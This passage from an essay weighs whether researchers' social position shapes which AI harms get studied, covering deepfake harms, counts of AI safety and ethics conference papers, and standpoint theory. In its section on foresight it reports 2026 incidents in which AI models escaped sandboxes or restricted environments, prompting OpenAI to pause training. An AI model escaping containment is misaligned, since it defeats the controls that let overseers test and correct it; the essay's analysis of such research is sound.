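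These explanations also account for the lack of research on live scams, which social position doesn't explain. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Scammers also clone people's voices and call their relatives to ask for money. Professors and their parents can receive such calls, yet Raza found no papers on detecting fakes in real time. This is good evidence that data and publishing habits matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect of gender, because Raza didn't examine who wrote the papers.

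### What happened in the elections

Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union. In Indonesia, a video that "revived" the dead dictator Suharto circulated widely before users and journalists identified it as fake.

Fake audio has come closer to affecting an election result. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, during a legal pause in campaign coverage, someone released a fake recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka. Nobody has established whether it changed the outcome. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice.

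Many political deepfakes aren't meant to deceive anyone. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 from the 2024 US presidential race and found that only 11.6% were both realistic and negative. Another 78.3% were unrealistic, such as pictures of candidates as superheroes or villains. The sample came from a database of known cases, so it may not represent what voters saw. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* uses a broader sample of 187,778 posts with images. It reports that 5.86% of the election-related images were deepfakes, but harmful ones received only 0.12% of views.

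It is too early for comparable research on the US midterms of November 2026. Results from 2024 may be a poor guide to the midterms if politicians themselves now use deepfakes more. Wack and colleagues write that officials from both major parties have recently used deepfakes. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, for example, Andrew Cuomo's team used a realistic one to attack Zohran Mamdani.

A few elections without a disaster don't show that the risk is small. If a deepfake had a one-in-ten chance of deciding each of the five elections that Raza lists, there would still be a 59% chance that deepfakes decided none of them (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Historians may never know what decided a close vote. The preparations may have prevented a disaster, but Raza found little sign of this, since people rather than detection software identified most of the known fakes.

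Some scholars had doubted the predictions beforehand. Sorell (2022) argued in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that deepfakes could do major political harm only under particular conditions in democracies with sophisticated mass media.

### Comparing the two harms

One political deepfake could affect a whole country, so the share of videos that are pornographic doesn't show which harm is larger. The RMIT survey allows a rough comparison. Australia, Britain and the United States have about 340 million adults, so the survey's 7% rate would mean about 24 million victims. Among victims, 87% reported some effect on their lives. If one in ten suffered serious harm, there would be 2.4 million serious cases.

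Now suppose deepfakes decided a national election in each of the three countries, and each adult lost a hundredth as much as someone with a serious case. The total loss would equal 3.4 million serious cases. The two harms would have the same expected magnitude if the probability of this outcome were about 70%. If each adult lost a tenth as much, a probability of 7% would be enough.

Someone who thinks a stolen election could start a war or end a democracy can therefore reasonably put political deepfakes first. But that view depends on an estimate of how likely such a disaster is, whereas millions of people say they have already experienced sexual deepfakes. Counting the children whom the survey left out would further raise the probability needed to justify putting political deepfakes first. Even for someone who takes the political danger seriously, the recorded harm makes it hard to justify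 doing almost no research on how to protect private victims.

The two harms also overlap. Cyber News' *AI deepfakes are targeting women in politics at alarming rates* describes a study that found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women, or about one in six congresswomen. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* documents 100 cases involving public officials in 14 countries. If sexual deepfakes keep women from running for office, they damage democracy too, though a list of cases can't show how many women they deter. Bates told MPs that she wished people worried about democracy would talk more about this.

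### How attention and the law changed

The first laws covered both sexual and political deepfakes. In 2019, California gave victims the right to sue people who make pornographic deepfakes of them and banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election, as Tech Brew (2019) reported. Virginia extended its ban on nonconsensual pornography to deepfakes the same year. State legislators therefore recognized the harm of sexual deepfakes early, although Congress took much longer to act.

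In October 2023, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas learned that classmates had made fake nude images of them. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post received tens of millions of views. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the case of a 14-year-old victim from his state and introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

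In September 2024, weeks after the school cases became public, South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Britain passed a law against creating them in 2025, though Bates complained that the government had refused to ban possessing them.

The American cases give some support to premise 3. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has described seeing a pornographic deepfake of herself, sponsored a bill to let victims sue the people responsible. That experience may have influenced her, but Cruz acted after learning of a constituent's case. A senator doesn't need to share a victim's social position to respond to her story or see its appeal to voters. News routines could also explain why these cases had more effect than earlier ones, since the cases gave reporters named victims and a sequence of events. Fame alone wasn't enough to produce that effect, because celebrities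 had been the main targets since 2017.

The harm was also growing as image generators became easier to use, so legislators who cared only about its scale would have had more reason to act in 2024 than in 2018. But more than seven years passed between the first Reddit forum and the federal law. If the earlier harm already justified action, that delay is long enough to count as a lasting gap.

Attention in other areas has changed less. Raza's single paper on sexual images of private people dates from 2025, after both the Swift case and the South Korean school cases. Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many American educators still knew little about the risks of deepfakes. According to a Guardian report summarized by AInauten, stories with terms for misogynistic abuse fell from 2.2% of online news worldwide in 2018 to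 1.3% in 2025. Those figures cover far more than deepfakes, so coverage of sexual deepfakes could have grown while the overall share fell.

Researchers could use state laws to test whether social position affected the response to deepfakes. American states banned sexual deepfakes in different years, and the share of women in their legislatures varies. The test would be whether legislatures with more women acted sooner, after allowing for party control and for local cases in the news. If they were faster on sexual deepfakes but not on election deepfakes, lawmakers' social position would be a better explanation than a general interest in regulating AI.

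## What AI safety and AI ethics researchers study

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro's count of conference papers suggests that AI safety researchers do neglect the people whom AI harms today, as critics say. But it also suggests that the critics' explanation, a preoccupation with the end of humanity, doesn't account for the neglect well. The count includes papers on AI ethics, the study of discrimination, privacy loss, unaccountable decisions and other harms of AI systems to people and groups.

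### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 76.5% came from machine learning conferences, 21.1% from language technology conferences, and 2.5% from three ethics conferences.

Silva and Oduro first used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other. They told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it put 8,374 papers into those two classes. A related model then read those papers with longer instructions and rated how central safety or ethics was to each one. Excluding papers that raised either topic only in passing left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

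Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running samples through a second model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of the first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper, and on 85% of the decisions about whether a concern was central. One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Large differences between the fields are therefore credible, though the researchers did not look for mistakes that both models made.

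The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, while their share stayed between about 5% and 7%.

### People and race in safety papers

About 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The safety figure is low partly because abstracts that warned only of catastrophe, such as human extinction, or of "harmful content" in general did not count as mentioning harm to people.

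Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro instructed the model to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. A paper testing whether a chatbot gives worse answers to Black users would therefore usually count as ethics rather than safety.

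Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the labels. The other two are more convincing. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences and 30 at the four machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears. Only three of the 254 abstracts described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety research.

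The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a safety paper's test for racial bias if it appeared only in the body. The true number is probably higher than eight. But the same limit applied to ethics papers, so it can't explain the whole difference.

Several papers framed and published as ethics research report that filters for toxic language, hate-speech detectors and alignment training (which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend) treat speakers of African American English unfairly. A safety researcher who reads only safety papers could miss a fault in the safety field's own tools.

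### Few papers on catastrophe

Silva and Oduro also sorted the safety papers by topic, and the result surprised them.

| Topic | What the researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model produces its answers | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
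| Scheming and deception | Test whether a model hides its aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Study whether AI could help make biological weapons | 1 | under 0.1% |
| All other topics | | 573 | 26.3% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. The four topics closest to catastrophic risk make up 1.3%, or 28 papers in six years. Only two papers are about controlling a misaligned model, and there should be far more if fear of extinction decided what safety researchers publish.

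Defenders of the usual charge could reply that 1.3% is too low. Someone who fears extinction may well study interpretability, because looking inside a model could expose hidden aims. Other topics are as clearly connected to loss of control, such as ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't check themselves (113 papers) and the theory of how goal-directed systems behave (37). Adding these two topics, along with monitoring (18) and models trained to misbehave for study (3), raises the total to 199 papers, or 9%. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where AI companies publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Their count, though a good guide to what the main conferences accept, is therefore a poor guide to the full range of work by researchers worried about extinction.

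Even 9% is a small share for a concern that is said to dominate the field. Convenience better explains the mix of topics. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, which require a model and a set of test questions but no human participants. Red-teaming and alignment training also help companies sell chatbots that don't produce embarrassing output. As chatbots spread, papers on attacking and constraining models rose from 18% of safety research in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while papers on the theory of goal-directed systems fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, but the direction of change is clear.

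### Separate circles of co-authors

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences. It mapped who had written with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random, so the dependence on a few well-connected people is mostly a feature of the whole co-author network. The fields are still modestly separated, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship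 links, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but their own model had classified only 27% of them that way. It had put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, safety was already a large field before ChatGPT, and its recent growth was less dramatic.

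The separation between safety and ethics researchers matters to premise 3 because researchers' topics can change with the people around them, as the coeducation study suggested. A safety researcher who never works with anyone in ethics gets few prompts to study what ethics researchers study. However, co-authorship can't show whether the separation or the difference in interests came first. People with different interests may have chosen different departments and conferences long before they could influence each other.

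Roytburg and Miller mention another reason for the divide, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. If this argument is right, some safety researchers avoid ethical questions because they see no way to make progress on them, not because of their views about whose harm matters.

### What companies and universities leave out

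Harm from AI systems already in use receives little study at companies or universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. They searched the papers for eight risks and settings, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers and found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with at least one of the eight.

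These are shares of all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety, so they aren't comparable with Silva and Oduro's percentages. The keyword search was also narrow. For medicine it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper about patients and diagnoses.

Commercial incentives seem to affect which faults companies study. Overall, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. The ratio was almost seven to one on misinformation (53 papers to 8) but nearly even on accuracy (28 to 24), which covers invented facts and coding errors. Customers notice a chatbot's errors and may cancel their subscriptions over them, but they are less likely to cancel because someone else used the chatbot to write propaganda.

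But if commercial incentives were the main reason for the neglect, universities should do much better than 6%. Professors have a different problem because only the companies can see how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, lack of data and the view that the danger lies in the model itself, but they don't separate the effects of the three. Releases of chat records offer a way to do so. If lack of data is the main obstacle, academic papers on medical or financial uses should multiply after each release, but if researchers simply care more about extinction, new data should make little difference.

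### Training, money and mentors

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about why the field does so little research with human participants. Respondents rated the risk from four scenarios, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction, and considered the last two the more serious dangers. The team found no significant disagreement about severity between technical researchers, those who study AI in its social setting and governance specialists.

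Researchers disagreed about methods. Those who study AI's social setting thought studies with human participants were more useful than benchmarks and simulations. Technical researchers shared this preference, but it was about two-fifths smaller. Many had little training in interviews and other qualitative work, and one thought such evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers.

Money and time also steer researchers toward computational work. After losing a grant, one interviewee gave up a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Mentors influence the choice of topic too. A doctoral student whose supervisor cares only about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

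Training, cost and supervision could therefore produce much of the pattern that Silva and Oduro found, even among people who take biased decisions as seriously as extinction. The survey is only moderate evidence for this. Its questions covered methods more than topics, and its sample of 93 could be too small to detect real differences of opinion. Most respondents came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, which probably attracts people who respect both. Over 90% lived in North America or Europe, so their agreement doesn't show what people elsewhere would think.

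Social position could also influence research through training, since class and gender affect who studies what. One interview suggests that social position can reverse the effect expected from premise 3. A woman in a theoretical research group said she avoided studies with human participants because colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research."

### The charge of privilege

The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists several ways AI could contribute to human extinction: more destructive warfare, dangerous advances in fields such as biology, and loss of control over a system more capable than people. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival.

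Many critics see existential risk from AI as a worry of comfortable people. Crawford suggested as much in 2016, and in 2023 The Washington Post described how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". In 2024 Gebru and Torres made a historical version of the charge in the journal *First Monday*, tracing the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They called the ideologies behind it the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four others. They argue that discriminatory attitudes survive in the AGI movement and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

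Silva and Oduro apply Wynter's critique of treating the white, bourgeois man as the model of humanity, and infer that AI safety researchers count a harm as a catastrophe only if it would reach such a man. They object in particular to the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". They argue that, by Wynter's reasoning, racism against Black people has already been catastrophic because it justified slavery and colonial rule. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a milder version of this criticism from the perspective of poorer countries. The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it questions ranking that risk first and asks whose livelihood is at stake in the fear.

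Silva and Oduro conclude from their count that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake." The count can't establish that, because most safety papers don't mention harm to anyone. A fairer comparison uses only the 246 safety papers that do mention harm to people. If these papers named Black communities as often as the corresponding ethics papers do (77 of 3,286), about six would name them, but none does. The gap is noticeable, but it could result from the rule that classifies most papers on biased language models as ethics.

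It is also unclear who fears extinction from AI. Comfort might leave people free to think about remote dangers, as Crawford supposed, but most comfortable people don't work on extinction risk. A survey comparing richer and poorer people with the same knowledge of AI would begin to answer the question.

### The reply from expected harm

The most common reply to the charge is that extinction would kill poor people as well as rich ones. If the world's roughly 8.3 billion people have an average of 40 years left, they would lose 332 billion years of life. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 over the next 30 years, the expected loss is 332 million years.

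Suppose that unfair or faulty AI decisions cause 100 million people a year to lose the equivalent of 1% of a year of healthy life each. That is 1 million years of healthy life annually, or 30 million over the same three decades. On these assumptions, the expected loss from extinction is 11 times larger, and the two would be equal if the probability of extinction were about 1 in 11,000. Africa has 19% of the world's people, so its share of the expected loss from extinction would be about 63 million years, twice the worldwide loss from unfair or faulty decisions. Someone who cared only about Africans could therefore put extinction first.

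*Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends this way of thinking against a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that even a small probability of enormous damage justifies attention. The calculation above reaches its result without assuming infinite stakes or counting unborn generations.

The expected-loss calculation requires a probability. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. At 5%, the expected loss would be 50 times as large as in the example. But these researchers have no track record of predicting extinctions, and they all chose to work on AI. A critic who puts the probability at one in a million can accept the arithmetic and still give priority to unfair decisions.

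Silva and Oduro's point about accumulated harm also raises the break-even probability. If AI helped entrench discrimination for a century instead of 30 years, the loss in the example would reach 100 million years of life, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3,300. The case for putting extinction first would also weaken if extinction risk were much harder to reduce than unfair decisions. The reply shows that concern about extinction can be reasonable whatever a person's background, but it doesn't explain why particular researchers have that concern.

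### The reply from foresight

Some researchers may instead have worried about loss of control because they foresaw it. This is a direct alternative to the social position explanation in premise 4, and events in 2026 have strengthened the case for foresight.

Heath (2026) reported in Time's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company also said it was rewriting its safety framework. Most of that framework dates from 2023, when many of the concerns in it were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes another pause in September, after a research model got out of a restricted environment.

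A company might exaggerate how dangerous its products are to make them seem powerful, but it is less likely to stop training for that reason, because stopping is expensive. These incidents are good evidence that early warnings about containment described a real problem. They are much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction, because a model that escapes a sandbox is still far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

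Foresight also explains the work of only a small part of the field. In 2020, safety accounted for 34 of the 6,946 papers that Silva and Oduro examined. The number rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, after ChatGPT had made the subject famous and attracted funding. Most of today's safety researchers began publishing on it when everyone else could also see that it was important. If the field as a whole had foreseen models escaping their sandboxes, its main conferences would probably have more than two papers on control.

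AI ethics researchers have shown foresight too. Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned about the risks of large language models in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. To test foresight, researchers could collect dated predictions from both fields between 2016 and 2021, remove the authors' names and ask independent judges which had come true. If the people who worried early about loss of control made more accurate predictions than their contemporaries, their concern probably reflected insight. Otherwise, social position would remain a possible explanation for their concern, along with money and fashion.

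### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Even a reasonable fear of extinction could do damage if it drew attention away from people AI already harms. Britain's House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, and many AI ethics researchers agree.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In two of the experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

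Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

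This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job loss. It doesn't show what happens after years of such coverage. It also provides little evidence about research or funding, because a foundation has to divide its money between problems, while a reader can worry about two at once.

Conference papers give a rough picture of research trends. While safety research was growing, the number of ethics papers rose 3.8-fold, compared with 2.9-fold for all accepted papers. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, a slight increase as a share of all accepted papers. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, but nearly 88% of the papers accepted in 2025 belonged to neither field, so both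 could grow a great deal by displacing research on making AI more capable.

Displacement is more plausible inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research on bias had waned, and they describe a shift at OpenAI from early studies of how people used its models toward existential risk and profitable products. Because the focus on risk and the focus on products grew together, competition for customers alone could explain the decline in research on bias. The pause in August 2026 shows that safety can also gain resources from areas other than research on bias, because OpenAI was then cutting back on training more powerful models.

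Tracking the budgets of individual funders would tell us more than another survey. When a foundation or a company starts a program on catastrophic risk, researchers could compare its spending on discrimination and privacy over the following years with that of similar organizations that didn't start one. Evidence that the new program replaced this spending would support the critics, even if the public remained worried about both kinds of harm.

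### The same questions about AI ethics

Silva and Oduro say that AI ethics is not a perfect contrast to AI safety, and the data in their tables support this. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of ethics papers, and privacy makes up another 22%. Some subjects remote from professors' lives receive very little attention.

| Main topic of the ethics paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% |
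| Privacy | 949 | 22.5% |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | 4.4% |
| Labor and data work | 58 | 1.4% |
| Global South and decolonial perspectives | 42 | 1.0% |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 | 0.6% |
| Public-sector AI | 25 | 0.6% |

A study of the face scans that Indian women must pass to collect rations would fit best under public-sector AI or surveillance, which together have 52 papers over six years. The number of relevant papers may be higher, because each paper counts only under its main topic, so a study of bias in welfare software could count under fairness instead. But the Global South, where most people live, is the main subject of only 1% of ethics papers.

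AI ethics researchers also keep some distance from the people their work is about. Over two-thirds of AI ethics papers use automated measurements, and only about 10% use data from participants. Of the 254 papers on race across AI ethics and AI safety, 137 refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general. Papers that name Black communities make up only 1.8% of ethics research and none of safety research.

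Convenience partly explains what ethics researchers study, as it does in safety. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, a subject with plenty of mathematical problems. At the two largest ethics conferences, researchers write more about governance, participation and accountability. The field's reliance on American datasets also comes partly from convenience.

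Premise 3 nevertheless fits AI ethics better than AI safety. Women are more common among researchers who specialize in AI and society, and many people in the field have encountered the kinds of discrimination they study. Most work in rich countries, and the harms they write about most often also affect people in those countries. Safety researchers are known for their concern about a danger nobody has experienced, but they mostly publish on problems they can study with a model and a benchmark. Critics who treat a match between researchers' lives and their topics as evidence of skew will find more of it in AI ethics.

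## Whether the origin of a concern counts against it

Many AI ethics researchers study harms close to their own lives, but that doesn't make the harms unreal or small. Joy Buolamwini began studying face software because it failed on her own face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A researcher with no personal stake who ran the same test would have got the same numbers.

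A critic who points to the origin of a concern may doubt that the harm exists, that it is as large as people think, or that it should rank above other harms. Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face software is enough to show that the fault exists, but not how much harm it does. The test also cannot establish how the harm should rank, because that depends on every competing harm as well.

### The debunking argument

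A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. Demsas's criticism of the debate about AI and jobs can be put in this form:

1. Job loss ranks high among AI harms because the people who write about AI fear for their own jobs.
2. They would have ranked it high whether the danger to the whole workforce was large or small.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
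4. The high rank of job loss in public debate is therefore no evidence that it deserves that rank.

This conclusion removes only one reason to think job loss matters. It does not affect the evidence from payroll records, job postings and surveys. Anyone who concludes from it that AI will not take jobs commits the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the origin of a claim as proof that the claim is false. It would also be a mistake to conclude that job loss should rank low among AI harms, because people who ignore the size of harms can still rank them correctly by luck.

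The claim that writers would have ranked job loss high in any case needs evidence, and it can be partly true. Suppose a reader thinks a harm near reporters' own lives is equally likely to be large or small, and reporters would cover it 90% of the time if it were large and 80% if it were small. Seeing the coverage should then raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the harm is large from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

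Suppose reporters would cover a distant harm 30% of the time if it were large and 5% of the time if it were small. For a reader who starts with a 50% estimate that the harm is large, coverage should raise that estimate to 86% (0.30 ÷ 0.35), while silence should lower it only to 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.65). These percentages are invented, but similar ones would support the same conclusion. Readers should discount what reporters write about their own troubles, give more weight to what they write about other people's, and infer little from silence about distant people.

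A critic can doubt a ranking without knowing anything about reporters' backgrounds, as the scant coverage of heart disease shows. The debunking argument also has the same limits whoever uses it. Even if extinction is a worry of comfortable people, as critics of AI safety say, that doesn't make it any less likely.

### Two groups with the same evidence

Imagine 90 researchers in Chicago and ten in Jaipur who have all read the same file on two harms, layoffs of American office workers and lost rations among Indian mothers. The file shows that the harms are equally large and tractable. Each researcher studies the one nearer home. Nobody has made a factual mistake, and everyone has a sensible reason, because it is easier to study a place where you speak the language and know whom to call.

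The outcome is still skewed. If each doubling of effort prevents the same amount of harm, one more researcher would do nine times as much good working on rations as on layoffs. Even a Chicago researcher who worked only half as well on an unfamiliar problem would do about 4.5 times as much good by switching. The split would stay at 90 to 10 even if the number of mothers without rations doubled. But if each city had 50 researchers, studying the nearest harm would have produced the right split, so the habit is not a fault in itself.

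Suppose a group in Chicago and a group in Jaipur have the same evidence about layoffs and lost rations, and someone asks each group which harm is larger. If the Chicago group says the layoffs and the Jaipur group says the rations, where they live can explain the difference, but the evidence can't, because it was the same for both. Both groups then have reason to distrust their rankings, but not to doubt that the layoffs and the lost rations are real.

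Real groups rarely have the same evidence. A researcher in Jaipur whose sister was turned away at a ration center may know things about the scans that nobody has recorded. Standpoint theorists start from such differences.

### Standpoint theory

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock gave standpoint theory a feminist form in a 1983 essay. She began with an idea from Marx, which the blog post *Being marginalized doesnt make you smarter* (2026) quotes from her essay: workers are able to see a class-divided society accurately, and capitalists are not. Hartsock argued that women's work, which includes raising children and feeding a household, offers a similar view of relations between the sexes. She thought hardship reveals how a society works only when its victims organize and study their situation together.

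The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, applied the idea to science. Scientists who repeat one another's experiments are good at catching values on which they differ, because one team's results will stand out, but they have no procedure for catching an assumption that the whole field shares. The usual rules of method also cover only how to test a hypothesis, not which problem to study. A paper on AI can therefore follow every rule of statistics and still address a minor harm that many others have already studied.

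Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is for researchers to examine their own assumptions and choice of problems as critically as their data. She thinks they can do this well only if they start from the lives of people at the margins. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Men who left the care of children, houses and sick relatives to women came to see that care as part of nature rather than as work, so they never asked why women did it. Harding looks to marginal lives for questions rather than answers, which may lie in the decisions of powerful people. Anyone can start from someone else's life, as Hegel, who was not a slave, did in the account of masters and slaves that inspired the theory.

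A low social position can also give people better evidence. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), describes Black domestic workers who saw white American families in private but never belonged to them. Judith Rollins, who did domestic work for six months as research, once wrote field notes for ten minutes while her employers talked in front of her, and they showed no sign of noticing. Collins thinks Black women in sociology occupy a similar position. They know the discipline from inside, and they notice when its studies leave Black women out or describe Black mothers in ways that don't match their own families.

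The philosopher Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes claims that critics of the theory often run together:

- Knowledge is situated, meaning that social position shapes and limits what people experience and how they understand it.
- Disadvantage can give an epistemic advantage, meaning that people with less power sometimes know certain things better than people with more.
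- A standpoint is an achievement, which people reach by reflecting critically on how their position affects what they know.

The claim that knowledge is situated is hard to deny, and the coeducation study supports something close to it, but epistemic advantage has to be shown case by case. The idea of an achieved standpoint is easiest to see in the 1999 report on women scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Wylie (2011) examines in *What Knowers Know Well*. Senior women there tended to see their small laboratories and low pay as private misfortunes until they compared notes. One of them, the biologist Nancy Hopkins, measured the laboratories with a tape measure. Each woman's experience was only a clue until the group put their experiences together and checked them.

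Researchers' social position can change what they study even without such reflection. Wylie describes how archaeologists began to study gender around the time women first made up more than 20% of a new generation in the field. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, but they still raised questions their predecessors had ignored. This suggests that hiring people from neglected groups could widen the range of AI harms studied, even if the new researchers have no interest in standpoint theory.

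### Objections and replies

Oppressed people don't automatically know better, though critics often accuse standpoint theorists of believing that they do. Wylie rejects the idea, and Tilton (2024), in *Woke Excuses for Ignorance*, calls it implausible and says standpoint theorists aren't committed to it. Tilton also argues that the theory must allow men to achieve feminist standpoints and white people to achieve Black feminist ones, because otherwise privileged people would have an excuse for staying ignorant.

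*Being marginalized doesnt make you smarter* makes a subtler objection, that marginalized people's perspectives are valuable because they are missing, not because they are inherently better. On this view, a field solves the problem once it includes the full range of experience. Harding would reply that social positions differ in more than how common they are in the field, because comfortable people have fewer occasions to question the arrangements that benefit them.

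Both views recommend listening to ration recipients when a field has hardly heard from them. The two views differ over what to do if people still disagree after everyone has been heard. In that case, it makes sense to ask what each person was able to observe. A woman turned away at a ration center knows better than a ministry official what happened there, but the official is better placed to know how many others were turned away.

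The philosopher Louise Antony named a deeper difficulty, the bias paradox, in 1993. Feminist critics fault scientists for bias but also hold that nobody is free of it. If bias is always a fault, the critics' own work is faulty too, and if it isn't, they need to explain what else is wrong with the work they criticize. Antony proposed judging a bias by whether it leads people toward the truth or away from it. Harding similarly argues that values which advance democracy have produced less distorted beliefs than other values have. That would be circular if "less distorted" meant "closer to what feminists believe", so Harding's argument needs a separate test of accuracy. Wylie supplies several, including fit with the evidence, consistency with other well-established knowledge and power to explain.

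A critic who says that social position biases AI researchers therefore also needs an estimate of harm that people in other positions can check. This doesn't completely remove the paradox, because social position can also affect the severity weights in the estimate.

Critics also object that a group's members disagree. One of the two main criticisms in Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory* is that the theory must treat members of an oppressed group as if they shared an essence. Collins never did this, since she expected Black women's experience to differ by class, region, age and sexual orientation. Harding says there is no typical woman's life and tells researchers to start from many lives that conflict.

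These replies answer the charge, but they make the theory less useful for ranking harms. American workers, for example, disagree widely about their own risk of losing a job to AI. A researcher who starts from workers' lives will find some who are worried and some who aren't, and will need other evidence to learn who is right. It is also unclear who decides whether someone has achieved a standpoint. If theorists recognize a standpoint only in people who agree with them, no worker's dissent could count against the theory.

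### Critics, missing words and invitations

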